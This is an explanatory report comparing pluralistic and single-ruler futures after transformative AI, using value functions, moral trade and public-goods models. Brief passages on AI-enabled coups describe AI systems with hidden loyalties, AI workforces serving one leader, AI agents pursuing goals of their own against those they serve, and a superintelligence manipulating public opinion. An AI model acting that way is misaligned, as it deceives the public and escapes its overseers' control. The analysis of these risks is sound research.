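# How much value to give up for a shared future rather than a single ruler after transformative AI

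## What is being compared, and where the question comes from

Advanced artificial intelligence may change who decides how the long-run future goes. Many people could keep deciding it together, through elections, treaties, markets or a division of resources, or one person could decide it alone, with machines to carry out the decisions. Anyone with definite views about what is good gives up some value by sharing the future, because other people want different things and much of the future will go toward those things.

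Suppose a woman believes that the best future is the one with the most happiness, in whatever kinds of being can feel it. She expects a shared future to realise about a tenth of what is possible by her values, and wonders whether that is acceptable. William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organisation Forethought, gives a similar figure as his own view in Forethought's *Better Futures* (2025), where he expects the future, if humanity survives, to be less than 10 per cent as good as the best feasible one. The woman would be giving up what this report calls *value loss*, the gap between an outcome and a stated benchmark, measured by a stated set of values, in this case her own. Her values may change after long reflection, so in the examples below "her own values" means the ones she holds now.

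### The transition

The *transition* is the period in which transformative AI reshapes the economy and the distribution of power. Writers on the subject usually have in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do most human intellectual work, and after it superintelligence (ASI), which would do that work far better than any person. Dorrell, in *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?*, describes a vision, common in Silicon Valley, of sustained growth of 20 to 30 per cent a year. An economy growing that fast doubles roughly every three years, and Dorrell asks whether democratic institutions could cope.

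Fast growth alone does not give one person control, but AI might, because it could replace the people rulers have always needed. A president who wants to ignore an election needs soldiers who obey, officials who keep working and citizens who pay their taxes, and any of them can refuse. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* describes three ways AI could remove that check: leaders could have an AI workforce loyal only to them, AI systems could have secret loyalties that are hard to detect, and a few people could have sole access to the capabilities a coup needs. The most likely plotters on this account are heads of state, military officials and leaders of frontier AI projects, and established democracies are also at risk.

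*By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* goes further, concluding that a global dictatorship is the default result even if a democracy builds the system and the system does what its builders want. It argues that liberal democracy depends on a balance of power in which no single bad actor can do too much damage, and that whoever controls a superintelligence can defeat any opposition. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, warned in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi that gradual developments could also leave a small elite in de facto control of the world's political and economic decisions, even without a coup.

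In *Liberalism Forever* (2026), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib doubt most of this. They see no obvious path from AGI built in liberal democracies to an institution that dominates everyone else. Elections, separated powers and individual rights exist to prevent that kind of dominance, and Goldstein and Salib don't see why people who benefit from these protections would agree to give them up. But courts and legislatures rely on people to carry out their orders, and the worry about coups is that AI could make those people unnecessary. Goldstein and Salib answer a related worry by saying that AI agents may have goals of their own, which would bring them into conflict with the leader they serve. This answer doesn't apply if the AI simply does what its owner wants.

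### Shared futures, single rulers and the cases in between

In a *pluralistic future*, many people or groups with different values set the course through voting, bargaining, markets or divided resources. Goldstein and Salib imagine one version spread across many planets, some of them isolated and self-governing, under layers of federation that have weaker rules the more widely they apply. A single world parliament that decides everything by majority vote would also count, though a minority might fare very differently under it.

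In a *single-ruler future*, one person holds secure final control, with AI that carries out that person's wishes. No dictatorship in history is a full example, because no dictator's control has been secure. Every dictator so far has grown old, depended on subordinates and had reason to fear them.

Two cases between these are harder to place. One is a small group with joint control of one AI system. In *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few people?* (2026), a debate with cousin_it on the forum LessWrong, Seth Herd says he thinks a reasonably cooperative group would be safer than one person, because roughly averaging its members' wishes would dilute those of a truly terrible member. The other is a world government. In Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), MacAskill and Hadshar take seriously the possibility that the first project to build AGI grows into a world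 government without anyone planning it. They would therefore prefer that project to belong to governments rather than a company, to include several democratic countries, and to run under a time-limited interim arrangement. *How to make the future better* offers Intelsat, the American-led international satellite organisation, as a partial model.

A world government of this kind is pluralistic if it answers to voters and close to a single ruler if it answers to its own head. A practical test is whether the people living under an arrangement can remove whoever controls the AI without that person's agreement. By this test, a constitution that exists only on paper does not make an arrangement pluralistic, and a group of five who cannot be voted out is much more like a single ruler than a democracy.

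### Three benchmarks for a loss

To say that a shared future is worth a tenth as much as the best one, the woman needs a scale of value. *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, defines one using gambles, with near-term extinction at the bottom and "eutopia", a nearly ideal future, at the top. Eutopia is more than twice as good as some other future if an even chance of eutopia or extinction is better than having that other future for certain. By the same reasoning, if the woman values the shared future at a tenth, she should be indifferent between it and a lottery with a one-in-ten chance of the best future and a nine-in-ten chance of extinction. If she prefers the shared future to that lottery, she values it at more than a tenth.

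A world can also score low on this scale without being bleak, because the top of the scale is so high. One contribution to the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* points out that our own world, even without its harm and pain, might reach only a tiny fraction of the value of a great future.

There are three things against which she might measure her loss:

- the best possible future by her values, which nobody is in a position to deliver;
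- a future under a ruler who shares her values exactly;
- a future under the ruler she would actually get, with each candidate weighted by how likely that person is to end up in charge.

An invented example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose extinction scores 0, the best possible future 100, and the shared future 10. A ruler with exactly her values scores 80 rather than 100, because such a ruler would still make mistakes. But she can't pick the ruler, and she thinks there is a 5 per cent chance of one who shares her values (80), an 85 per cent chance of one who wants other things and has little interest in hers (4), and a 10 per cent chance of one whose rule she would consider worse than extinction (minus 20). The average is 4 + 3.4 − 2, or 5.4.

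| Benchmark | Score | The shared future, at 10, is |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible future | 100 | 90 points short |
| Ruler who shares her values exactly | 80 | 70 points short |
| Ruler she would actually get | 5.4 | 4.6 points ahead |

The same shared future looks very wasteful in the first two rows and fairly good in the last. The indifferent ruler scores below the shared future because people who agree with her hold some resources and votes when power is shared, and none under that ruler. The result is also sensitive to the probabilities. If she raised the chance of a like-minded ruler from 5 per cent to a little over 11, and lowered the chance of an indifferent one to match, the two options would score the same.

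Sharing her values exactly is a demanding condition. MacAskill and Moorhouse, in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), consider two people who both accept classical utilitarianism, the view that one should maximise total happiness. They could still disagree about what happiness is, which kinds of brain or machine produce it most efficiently, and which experiences are best. If technology let them pursue any of these answers to the limit, each might regard the other's ideal future as mostly wasted. If that is right, a ruler who describes his values in the same words as hers may still belong in the 85 per cent.

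Goldstein and Salib give an example with the same structure. A small group with good morals plans to seize power and end democracy. If it succeeds, the future is worth 50 per cent of the maximum, but its chance of success is only 20 per cent. The seizure's expected value is therefore 10 per cent, far below the 45 per cent that keeping markets and democracy would yield for certain. This calculation treats a failed seizure as worth nothing, which may be too low or too high, and the 45 per cent is an assumption. Their more general point does not depend on that figure. Liberal institutions would be the best choice even if they achieved only 10 per cent of what is physically possible, provided no other institutions would achieve that much.

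Comparing a shared future with the best possible future still shows how much there is to gain by improving the shared one, but it is a poor guide to choosing between a shared future and a single ruler, because the best possible future is not one of the options.

### Judging an outcome and being permitted to bring it about

Suppose the numbers had come out the other way, convincing the woman that one particular candidate would do far better by her values than a shared future would. She would then know which outcome to prefer, but not whether she may help him take power. Similarly, a man may be right that he would spend his neighbour's savings more wisely, but that doesn't entitle him to take them.

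This distinction applies to a prediction Herd makes in the comments below the LessWrong debate. He predicts that good people who could seize control without bloodshed would hesitate at first, but would "get over their deontological hangups" once an AGI told them that holding back would probably end in disaster. A deontological view is one on which some acts are wrong even if they have the best results. Herd may be right about what people would do, but someone who holds such a view regards the "hangup" as a reason not to seize control, and learning more about the results does not remove that reason. His case is also unusually favourable to seizing power, since the alternative he describes is that everyone may die or live under a permanent dystopia. Many people who accept moral prohibitions allow exceptions to avert a catastrophe, but far fewer would allow one to raise the value of the future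 from 10 points to 80.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also ask whether their reasoning tells people to seek power for themselves. If nobody else would come to share your values, however long they reflected, then by your values most of the future is lost unless you control it. They respond mainly by looking at results. Someone who starts with a billionth of the world's power and multiplies it a hundredfold over a lifetime still gains less than a millionth of what total control would bring. They think a person can do more good by assuming that reflection would lead many people to the same moral view, and by working to make the shared future survive and go well. They make an exception for anyone who could multiply their power enormously, as the head of a leading AI project might. An argument from results alone gives such a person little reason to hold back, so whether it is permissible to seek that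 power matters most in this case.

### Legitimacy and stability

*Legitimacy* is a ruler's or a procedure's right to decide for others. Theories differ over whether that right comes from consent, fair procedure or good results. *Perceived legitimacy* is people's acceptance of the ruler or procedure, and either can exist without the other. Herd mentions in passing that a ruler could have a superintelligence make everyone think very highly of him. People would then accept him whether or not he had a right to rule. Legitimacy can affect the woman's judgement in two ways. She may think a world in which people have no say is a worse world, in which case legitimacy belongs in the scores above. Or she may think that nobody has the right to impose even a better world, in which case legitimacy limits what anyone may do, whatever the scores are. She can hold both views, but she should not count the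 same objection twice.

*Stability* is an arrangement's capacity to last without violent contests over who is in charge. It affects the scores because a shared future worth 10 points is worth less if it is likely to collapse into war or one person's rule. Goldstein and Salib rely here on a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. In that model, the rich promise to share their wealth when the poor threaten revolt, the poor expect the promise to lapse once the danger has passed, and extending the vote makes the promise hard to break. Herd thinks AI undoes this kind of balance, since wide access to systems that can invent new weapons gives an advantage to whoever uses them first. Stability can also be harmful, because the rule of a perfectly secure ruler might be very stable and his mistakes would last with it, in the extreme case forever, which writers on the subject call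 lock-in.

### The recent debate

People have argued about wise rulers and popular government since antiquity, but the debate in this form is only a few years old. MacAskill and Moorhouse argued in 2025 that the best futures are a narrow target, that the most likely way to reach it is some agreement on values combined with trade between different moral views, and that concentrated power makes success less likely. They were surprised by how many readers of their drafts thought that even a global dictator would have a good chance of discovering and pursuing what is good. Goldstein and Salib replied in 2026 that this literature focuses too much on ideal outcomes and too little on institutions, and that markets and democracy are the best available means of reaching good outcomes. In the LessWrong exchange of the same year, Herd and cousin_it revised their statements in response to each other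 over about ten rounds in a month. Herd argued that secure power would probably make an ordinary person better, with a 1 to 10 per cent risk of something horrible, while cousin_it argued that the more power rulers have over people, the worse they treat them. Both would prefer that nobody built an AI that could give one person such power, or that the AI followed human morality rather than one person's orders.

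These authors disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they make different comparisons. MacAskill and Moorhouse measure against the best feasible future, Goldstein and Salib measure against other institutions, and the two LessWrong writers compare obedient AI controlled by a few people with obedient AI controlled by many.

The first step is to estimate how much a shared future loses by one's own values before anyone bargains, then add what trade and shared goals win back and subtract what threats destroy. The total depends on the procedure, so the next step is to choose between voting, bargaining and dividing resources. One then has to predict what a single ruler would do, consider what the record of democracies and dictatorships adds to that prediction, and estimate how much the winner would lose in a contest for sole control. Only then can one decide how much weight to give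 legitimacy. Before reaching a conclusion, one checks the answer against the shortcomings that people already tolerate in their governments.

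## Measuring what a shared future loses by your own values

The woman was guessing when she valued a shared future at a tenth of the best one. To calculate the figure, she needs to know what share of all resources will go toward things she values, and how much better the future gets as that share grows. The share is hard to predict, but how value grows with resources usually matters more.

### One share and three value functions

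Suppose a person and everyone who shares her values end up with a thousandth of all resources. They use their share as well as anyone could, and what others do with the rest is neither good nor bad by her values. Suppose also that total resources are a billion units, where one unit is the smallest amount that can support anything she values. Her side then has a million units.

She may have *linear values*, meaning that doubling the resources, if they are used well, always doubles the value. Total utilitarians, who rank futures by the sum of everyone's wellbeing, are the usual example. A thousandth of the resources then gives a thousandth of the value, so she loses 99.9 per cent of it.

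The value she gets from resources may instead grow with their logarithm, so that each tenfold increase adds the same amount. If one unit has zero value, a million units are six tenfold increases above it and a billion are nine, so a million units give her six ninths, or about 67 per cent, of the value of a billion.

Or she may have *saturating values*, which a small share of all resources satisfies almost fully. For example, she might want one rich and lasting civilisation and care little whether there are a thousand more. If that takes about 100,000 units, her side has ten times what it needs, and her values are nearly 100 per cent satisfied. If it took ten million units, the same kind of function would put the figure below 10 per cent. So she loses little by sharing only if her share covers what she needs.

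| Value function | Fraction of the maximum from x units | A thousandth of resources gives | Share needed for half the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | x / 1,000,000,000 | 0.1% | 50% |
| Logarithmic | log x / log 1,000,000,000 | about 67% | about 0.003% |
| Saturating | 1 − e^(−x / 100,000) | over 99.99% | about 0.007% |

Because the scale of value is defined by gambles, each result corresponds to a choice between lotteries. With linear values, she should be indifferent between her side getting a guaranteed thousandth of everything and a one-in-a-thousand chance of it getting everything, with extinction otherwise. With logarithmic values, the chance of getting everything would have to be two in three for her to be indifferent, and with saturating values almost a certainty. If she would refuse the one-in-a-thousand gamble, her values are probably not linear. She might also refuse because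 she thinks nobody should gamble with other people's lives, but that is an objection to the act of gambling and doesn't change her scores.

The woman wanted as much happiness as possible, so her values are linear. To expect a tenth of the best future's value, she must think that people like her will direct about a tenth of all resources, or that other people will produce a lot of happiness while pursuing other goals.

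### Why the best futures may be a narrow target

The calculation assumed that her side uses its share perfectly. *No Easy Eutopia* argues that this is much harder than it sounds, because a future in which everyone is rich, free and content could lose most of its value through a single mistake that nobody in it notices.

Suppose most people in that future are digital. If the law makes them property, they may be far worse off than they could have been. If it gives them votes, they may soon outnumber biological humans and run society, which would be a disaster for anyone who thinks human values have special importance. Settling distant stars raises a similar problem. Some environmentalists would want nearly all of space left as a nature reserve, which other people would regard as an enormous waste. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that there is often no option that is safe on most reasonable moral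 views, though they don't claim to know the right answers.

They model the value of the future as a product of factors. Suppose there are five, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each scored from 0 to 1. If every factor scores 0.5, the future is worth 0.5 to the fifth power, or about 3 per cent of the best possible. One low score can make the product small even when the average is high. For example, the six scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 have a mean of 0.78 but a product of 0.02. If the five factors are independent and each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average future is also worth about 3 per cent, and fewer than one in a thousand is worth more than half.

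These results depend on multiplying the factors and on the factors being independent. If the woman averaged them instead, the expected value would be 50 per cent. If she multiplied them but they always rose and fell together, it would be about 17 per cent. Multiplication fits some ordinary cases. For example, a person with good friends, interesting work and severe chronic pain may have a life much closer to the median than to the best. Independence is harder to believe, because a society wise enough to get one of these questions right would probably do better on the others too.

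The essay's second argument doesn't depend on the factors. It calls a moral view "fussy" if futures worth more than half the maximum are very unlikely (below 1 per cent, say) unless people deliberately aim at what is best, and "easygoing" if such futures are common. It then examines which value functions are easygoing.

Under linear values, a future can fall far short of the best possible in both quantity and quality. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so an ideal civilisation that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one part in 20 billion of the possible value. MacAskill and Moorhouse also think that the best uses of matter and energy are far better than nearly all others. They cite a survey in which more than half the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This is thin evidence about minds that don't exist yet,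 but if MacAskill and Moorhouse are right, the two shortfalls multiply. A thousandth of the resources, used a hundredth as well as possible, would yield a hundred-thousandth of the maximum value.

They spend little time on functions like the logarithm, which grow ever more slowly but have no upper limit. On such functions, the value of one region depends on what exists elsewhere, an objection they also raise against bounded views. A tiny chance of an astronomically large future can also still outweigh a guaranteed good one. By their reasoning, the reassuring 67 per cent in the table belongs to one of the less plausible views.

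A view that puts a ceiling on value is easygoing only if the ceiling is low and applies to the difference that humanity makes. If the ceiling applies to the whole universe, and the universe contains many other civilisations, humanity can change the total only slightly. Any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch, so in practice value is linear over the range that humanity can affect.

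Even then, much depends on how one counts bad things. Compare a world that has ten units of good and one of bad with a smaller world that has five units of good and no bad. Suppose value follows the curve 1 − e^(−x), with a mirror image for bads. Someone who counts goods and bads together subtracts one from ten and then applies the curve, which gives the larger world 99.99 per cent of the maximum value and the smaller one 99.3 per cent. Someone who counts them separately applies the curve to each and then subtracts. The smaller world stays at 99.3 per cent, but the larger one falls to about 37 per cent, because its ten units of good add almost 100 percentage points and its one unit of bad takes away about 63.

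MacAskill and Moorhouse extend this to a civilisation spread across all 10²² reachable stars. If a free and happy solar system has more than half the maximum possible value, and bads are counted separately from goods but weighted equally, then one part in 10²² going toward bads is enough to keep the whole civilisation below half the maximum. This changes the last row of the table, because the woman could have saturating values and a share that more than covers her needs, and still lose most of the future's value to cruelty in a small region that belongs to other people.

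Counting goods and bads together avoids this and gives an easygoing view, but MacAskill and Moorhouse find it hard to accept. A future with a million galaxies of misery, offset exactly by galaxies of happiness, would be no better than extinction, yet adding one pleasant solar system would raise its value to more than half the maximum. And if bads have no lower limit, a small chance of a terrible future can outweigh a large chance of a wonderful one, so extinction starts to look attractive.

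### Is a free and abundant world already close to the best?

One could object that this reasoning overlooks what people want. The essay describes a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live at any one time, wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and animals and digital beings suffer very little. Someone who mainly wants people to live as they choose may see little room for improvement.

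MacAskill has argued for this objection himself, in a written debate on the Effective Altruism Forum (Tremlett 2025, *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*). He described a similar world, confined to the solar system and due to end with the Sun in about five billion years. If value is linear, having that world for certain is roughly as good as a one-in-10²² chance of an ideal society around every reachable star, with extinction otherwise. He found this "wild" and called it the most serious problem he sees for classical utilitarianism. He was also reluctant to accept a 10 per cent chance of a world 20 times the size with a 90 per cent chance of extinction, even though this doubles the expected value if value is linear, so the difficulty is not limited to tiny probabilities.

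Other participants gave reasons for a limit that don't rest on intuitions about gambles. Andreas Mogensen, a philosopher at Oxford, pointed out that the axioms of expected utility theory require a bounded utility function when extended in the most natural way to gambles with infinitely many outcomes. The limit could still be so high that a solar system would be far below it. David Manheim asked whether a life identical to an existing one adds as much value as a different life. If repetition adds little, a limited number of people might be enough to achieve most of the possible value.

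The replies were also strong. Tyler John, a grantmaker with a doctorate in philosophy, thought it odd that a trillion people would be great but any more would add nothing. Seth Herd, one of the two LessWrong debaters, asked anyone who rejects a simple sum, "who exactly is worth less than the others?" Michael St Jules, an independent researcher, worried that flattening functions lead people to favour themselves, or the beings whose moral importance they feel surest of.

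MacAskill conceded in Tremlett's symposium that views with diminishing value have serious problems too, and that he had no positive view he was excited about. This weakens the essay's argument, which relies largely on showing that each easygoing view has a consequence that is hard to believe. Linear values have one as well, so that kind of argument can't settle the matter. The essay also covers only views that can rank any two prospects. For someone who finds a small free world and a vast alien one incomparable, the percentage of value lost is undefined.

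Moorhouse allows some room for optimism. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, he calls it coherent to want your own region to go as you like and to need only that everywhere else avoid what you find repugnant, though he doubts this position is as secure as it looks. A reader there accepts that the target is narrow but asks why anyone should aim for it. If people will probably miss, they might do better to look for a very good, stable and reachable future. This objection challenges the assumption that a large loss should dominate the decision, without changing the size of the loss.

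### MacAskill's estimates and what they rest on

MacAskill's own estimate has changed. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he thought that the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, was less than 1 per cent of what it might be. Some of the arguments that later went into the *Better Futures* essays raised his estimate to about 10 per cent, and analysing them in more depth lowered it slightly, to between 5 and 10 per cent. His first estimate implies that the best future is more than a hundred times as good as the expected one, while his latest implies that it is ten to twenty times as good.

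These percentages are measured against the best feasible future, which *No Easy Eutopia* defines as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, as judged by someone much better informed than anyone is now. So the scale depends on an estimate that nobody can yet make.

MacAskill revised his figures because of arguments about ethics and about how people will behave after the transition, not because of new observations. The figures are one well-informed person's judgement of what those arguments imply, and they carry much less weight than a forecast from someone whose past forecasts of similar things can be checked. They are also expected values, so a figure of 5 to 10 per cent doesn't mean that most futures fall in that range. In the five-factor model, the average is 3 per cent, but the median future is worth less than 1 per cent.

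John's estimate in Tremlett's symposium was far lower, about 0.0001 per cent. He expects our descendants to use nearly all the energy in the universe, mostly for copies of human minds and for digital slaves, which he considers very inefficient ways of producing value. MacAskill replied that such a low figure is hard to maintain for anyone who admits they could be wrong about the model or about ethics. When pressed, John made up some numbers as an illustration. He allowed a one-in-thirty chance that people with his general outlook would settle on the same values, and supposed that a twentieth of elites would come to share that outlook. Multiplying these gives an expected share of one in 600, or about 0.17 per cent, more than a thousand times his original estimate. Even a small chance that a much more hopeful view is right is enough to raise the expected share well above one in a million. John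 said only that the exchange made him a bit less pessimistic.

### Uncertainty about your own values

The same reasoning applies to the woman's values, which she might doubt. Suppose she gives 30 per cent credence to the linear function, 30 to the logarithmic and 40 to the saturating one. If she scores extinction at 0 and the best future at 100 on each, her thousandth is worth

0.3 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 67 + 0.4 × 100 ≈ 60.

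She loses 99.9 per cent on the linear view, but she gives that view only 30 per cent credence, so it contributes about 30 points of loss. The logarithmic view adds another 10 points and the saturating view almost nothing, so her total loss is about 40 points.

This sum assumes the same difference in value between extinction and the best future on all three views, a choice Forethought's essay calls arbitrary. Suppose she thinks the best future matters a hundred times as much if the linear view is right, because so much more good is possible. The linear view then dominates the sum, and the same thousandth, with the same credences, is worth about 2 per cent of the maximum instead of 60.

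MacAskill and Moorhouse argue against the equal-distance method with an example from astronomy. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the reachable universe was more than a billion times larger than they had thought. The method implies that someone weighing a project of fixed size should then have given linear values less than a billionth of their former weight in the decision, merely because the maximum had grown, which seems absurd. One alternative they consider adjusts the scales so that a typical variation in outcomes counts equally on every view. Another compares the views in pairs, looking for outcomes whose value both views agree on.

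To show how much the method matters, they compare a cautious option with an ambitious one. The cautious option has a 90 per cent chance of common-sense utopia, a 5 per cent chance of eutopia and a 5 per cent chance of extinction. The ambitious option has a 70 per cent chance of eutopia, a 20 per cent chance of extinction and a 10 per cent chance of dystopia. If every view is given the same difference in value between extinction and the best future, the cautious option wins easily and the ambitious one is far worse than extinction. Equalising typical variation puts the cautious option only slightly ahead. The pairwise comparison puts the ambitious option far ahead.

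On the methods they find most plausible, linear values have more at stake, so those values should get more weight than the woman's credence in them suggests. They also mention a counterargument. If linear values get more influence wherever there is more to gain, most of their influence should be in possible worlds far richer than ours, leaving them little influence over what anyone does here. Nobody has settled which method is right, so she shouldn't trust a total that only one method supports.

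### Errors that distort the sum

People who calculate such losses often treat their present opinions as final. John, for example, thinks that perhaps nobody else has exactly his values and that small differences between value systems waste almost everything. When MacAskill asked in Tremlett's symposium whether this made John's own future self a threat, John agreed that this worried him. He wondered whether his best option was to have himself frozen, in the hope that someone would later upload his mind with its values fixed. A person who expects to learn something about ethics has reason to avoid this conclusion, because some of what looks like a loss today may be a loss only by views she will give up.

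St Jules, by contrast, is close to certain that creating happy people is not a benefit in itself. He doesn't think there is an objective fact about this, and he expects to still endorse the view after reflection because it is among his strongest moral intuitions. Another participant doubted that anyone should be so sure about such a hard question. If the woman, like St Jules, expects reflection to leave her values unchanged, she can calculate the loss using her present values. If she thinks reflection might change them, she should weight the values she could end up with by how likely she thinks each is, leaving out changes that come from manipulation or fatigue.

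Comparing percentages from different scales is just as common. Suppose her neighbour has saturating values and puts the worth of a shared future at 95 per cent, while she puts it at 10. It doesn't follow that he benefits more from it than she does, or that she would gain more from an alternative, because their percentages refer to different maxima. John's 0.0001 per cent and MacAskill's 5 to 10 per cent are also on different scales, since each man judges by his own moral views as well as his own predictions. One person's percentages can rank the options for that person, but adding percentages across people or theories requires a further argument about how the scales relate.

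The thousandth calculation can also mislead because, for simplicity, it treats whatever other people do with their resources as worth nothing to her. By most people's values, that is far too pessimistic, since a neighbour who raises happy children or protects a forest adds something to the world even if he doesn't know her moral theory. It can also be too optimistic, if the neighbour uses his share to hurt someone.

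## Adding what trade and shared goals win back, and subtracting threats

The woman's side holds only a thousandth of all resources, but it can influence what happens to the rest. She can trade with her neighbours or pool resources with them for something they all want. Either would make a shared future better by her values. Threats would make it worse, and for some kinds of value they could take away more than trade adds.

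### How moral trade works

*Moral trade* is an exchange that makes the world better according to each party's moral views. *Moral Trade*, by the philosopher Toby Ord (2015), gives the example of two friends, Victoria and Paul. Victoria is a vegetarian because she wants animals to suffer less. Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty abroad. He doesn't think animals matter morally, and he eats meat because it is a bit more convenient. They agree that he will give up meat and she will give 1 per cent of her income to fight poverty. Each makes a small sacrifice for something they consider much more important. Ord's definition is slightly wider. It covers any trade that a difference in moral views makes possible, so it would also include Victoria paying a stranger to give up meat.

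People with opposed goals can trade too. Suppose Rebecca is about to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity and Christopher $1,000 to a gun control charity. The two gifts roughly cancel out, so both would do better to send the money to Oxfam, which they both like. This works even if they disagree about the facts. If each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other side's, each sees the two gifts together as worth a net $500 to their own cause. Sending $2,000 to Oxfam is still better, provided each thinks a dollar there does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their own cause.

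Ord finds it striking how little of this trade there is. During the 2000 and 2004 US presidential elections, websites let voters in different states swap votes. For example, an Al Gore supporter in a safe state could vote for Ralph Nader in exchange for a Nader supporter in a swing state voting for Gore. Another site planned to cancel out donations to the two main parties in 2012 and send the money to charity, but it closed before any trades happened, presumably for legal reasons.

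The main obstacle, according to Ord, is trust. Victoria has to know both that Paul is avoiding meat and that he wouldn't have given it up anyway. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect superintelligence to make contracts reliable and very easy to arrange, which would help Victoria check what Paul eats. But a contract can't show what he would have eaten without it, and if he were already losing his taste for meat, he would have a reason to hide that.

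### Different resources and joint goods

After the transition, groups that want different resources can recover value by dividing them accordingly. In Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill imagines environmentalists wanting to preserve natural ecosystems and utilitarians wanting to spread joy as widely as possible. If the environmentalists keep the Earth and the utilitarians settle distant galaxies, both get most of what they want. People might also trade because some want resources sooner, or because some are more willing to take a chance on a galaxy that aliens may already occupy.

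These trades work best when one side is easy to satisfy. If all the woman's neighbours had saturating values and wanted only the Milky Way, they could give her the other 20 billion or so reachable galaxies and lose almost nothing they value. She would then lose very little by sharing.

But she is likely to have rivals for those galaxies. Very rich people soon satisfy the wants that fade as they have more. That leaves their linear preferences, the wants that don't fade, and these need not be noble. MacAskill's example is someone who collects galaxies like stamps. He and Moorhouse offer a rough guess that if one person in N has altruistic preferences, then among people with linear preferences the share is about ten in N. If the altruists are the woman's thousandth and all agree with her, her side might end up with about a hundredth of the distant galaxies, which is ten times the share she started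 with but still far from all of them. The guess also implies that nine people in ten would leave the distant galaxies to others, which nobody can check today.

The other way is to build a *joint good*, which satisfies two views with the same resources. For example, people who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom could create a society whose members are both blissful and wise.

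By pursuing a joint good, two equal groups with linear values can at most double the value each achieves. Suppose each group controls half of all resources and gets nothing from what the other does. Working separately, each achieves half of the maximum by its own values. A joint good could at best bring both close to the full maximum. One that achieved 60 per cent of the maximum on each view would raise the value by a factor of only 1.2, and at 40 per cent the groups would do better working separately.

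A hundred equal groups could in principle gain a factor of a hundred, but only if one use of resources were nearly the best on a hundred different views. In Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), Tom Davidson, William MacAskill and Mia Taylor doubt that such a use would exist in most cases.

The limit of two depends on the groups being equal. A small group could gain much more if its neighbours added something it valued to everything they built. For instance, people who care little about the welfare of digital beings might still agree to improve it if doing so took few resources and they got something in return. This is harder when both sides have linear values, because each side's best use of resources is probably very specific, and changing it to suit someone else may ruin it.

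Having similar values doesn't always increase the gains from trade. In an example from MacAskill and Moorhouse, Annie and Bob both care about worship but have different gods, while Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Annie and Bob can't worship both gods at once, so each probably has more to gain from a deal with Claudia than with the other.

### Paying for something everyone values a little

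The gains can be much larger if people with different values also share a goal. A *moral public good* is something many people want to exist for moral reasons, but each would rather others paid for. Describing this problem in 1962, Milton Friedman wrote that people might be "willing to contribute to the relief of poverty, provided everyone else did" (quoted by Forethought). The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued in *Moral public goods* (2020) that heavy taxes to help peasants can be in the interest of the nobles who pay them.

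Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor imagine a million people who each own a galaxy. Each person can use their galaxy for a private project, such as running simulations of themselves, or for something everyone values. They all value their own project a thousand times as much as the shared good, and value other people's projects at almost nothing. Without an agreement, they would all choose private projects. If they all agreed to fund the shared good instead, each would get a million times as much of something they value a thousandth as much, which is a thousandfold gain.

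Their fuller model has 10 billion people and total wealth of $100 trillion. People can buy basics such as food and shelter, which matter less the more of them one has. They can also buy private projects or contribute to the shared good. Someone who spends x dollars on basics and y dollars on private projects, in a world that spends g dollars on the shared good, has a utility of

u = √x + 0.025y + (5 × 10⁻¹²)g.

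A dollar spent on private projects is therefore worth 5 billion times as much to the spender as a dollar spent on the shared good. People decide what to buy based on how much utility the next dollar would add. A dollar spent on private projects always adds 0.025, while a dollar spent on basics adds 1/(2√x), which falls as x, the amount spent on basics, rises.

Suppose first that a dictator controls all the wealth. He buys basics until the next dollar adds only 0.025. That happens when √x = 20, so he spends $400 on them. The shared good would add only 5 × 10⁻¹² per dollar, so he spends the rest of the $100 trillion on his private projects.

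Now suppose everyone has an equal share of $10,000 and decides alone how to spend it. Each person faces the same comparison as the dictator, so each spends $400 on basics and $9,600 on private projects. Across 10 billion people, this comes to $4 trillion on basics and $96 trillion on private projects, and the shared good again gets nothing.

Finally, suppose they can make a binding agreement that everyone will contribute equally. For each dollar a person gives, the shared good now receives $10 billion, so the dollar adds 10¹⁰ × 5 × 10⁻¹², or 0.05. This is twice what it would add if spent on private projects, so people stop funding those. They buy basics until another dollar of basics adds only 0.05, which happens when √x = 10. Each person therefore spends $100 on basics and gives the other $9,900 to the shared good.

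| Who decides | Basics | Private projects | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dictator | $400 | Almost $100 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people, separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people, by agreement | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

The agreement raises each person's utility from 260 to 505. People still care about the shared good only a five-billionth as much as their own projects, but 99 per cent of all wealth now goes to it. If the woman wants what the shared good provides, this could be worth far more to her than anything she could buy with her own thousandth.

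The result depends heavily on how many people join the agreement and how much they care about the shared good. If only 4 billion people joined, a dollar given to the shared good would add 0.02, less than it would add if spent on private projects, so the shared good would get nothing. The same would happen if all 10 billion joined but cared less than half as much about it. Davidson and his co-authors think that ratios of a few thousand or a few million between private and shared goods are quite plausible, and ratios of a few billion somewhat plausible. With a ratio of a few thousand, an agreement among a few thousand people would be enough to fund the shared good, so this argument supports dividing power among more people than that only if the ratio is higher.

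### Free-riding and the case for taxes

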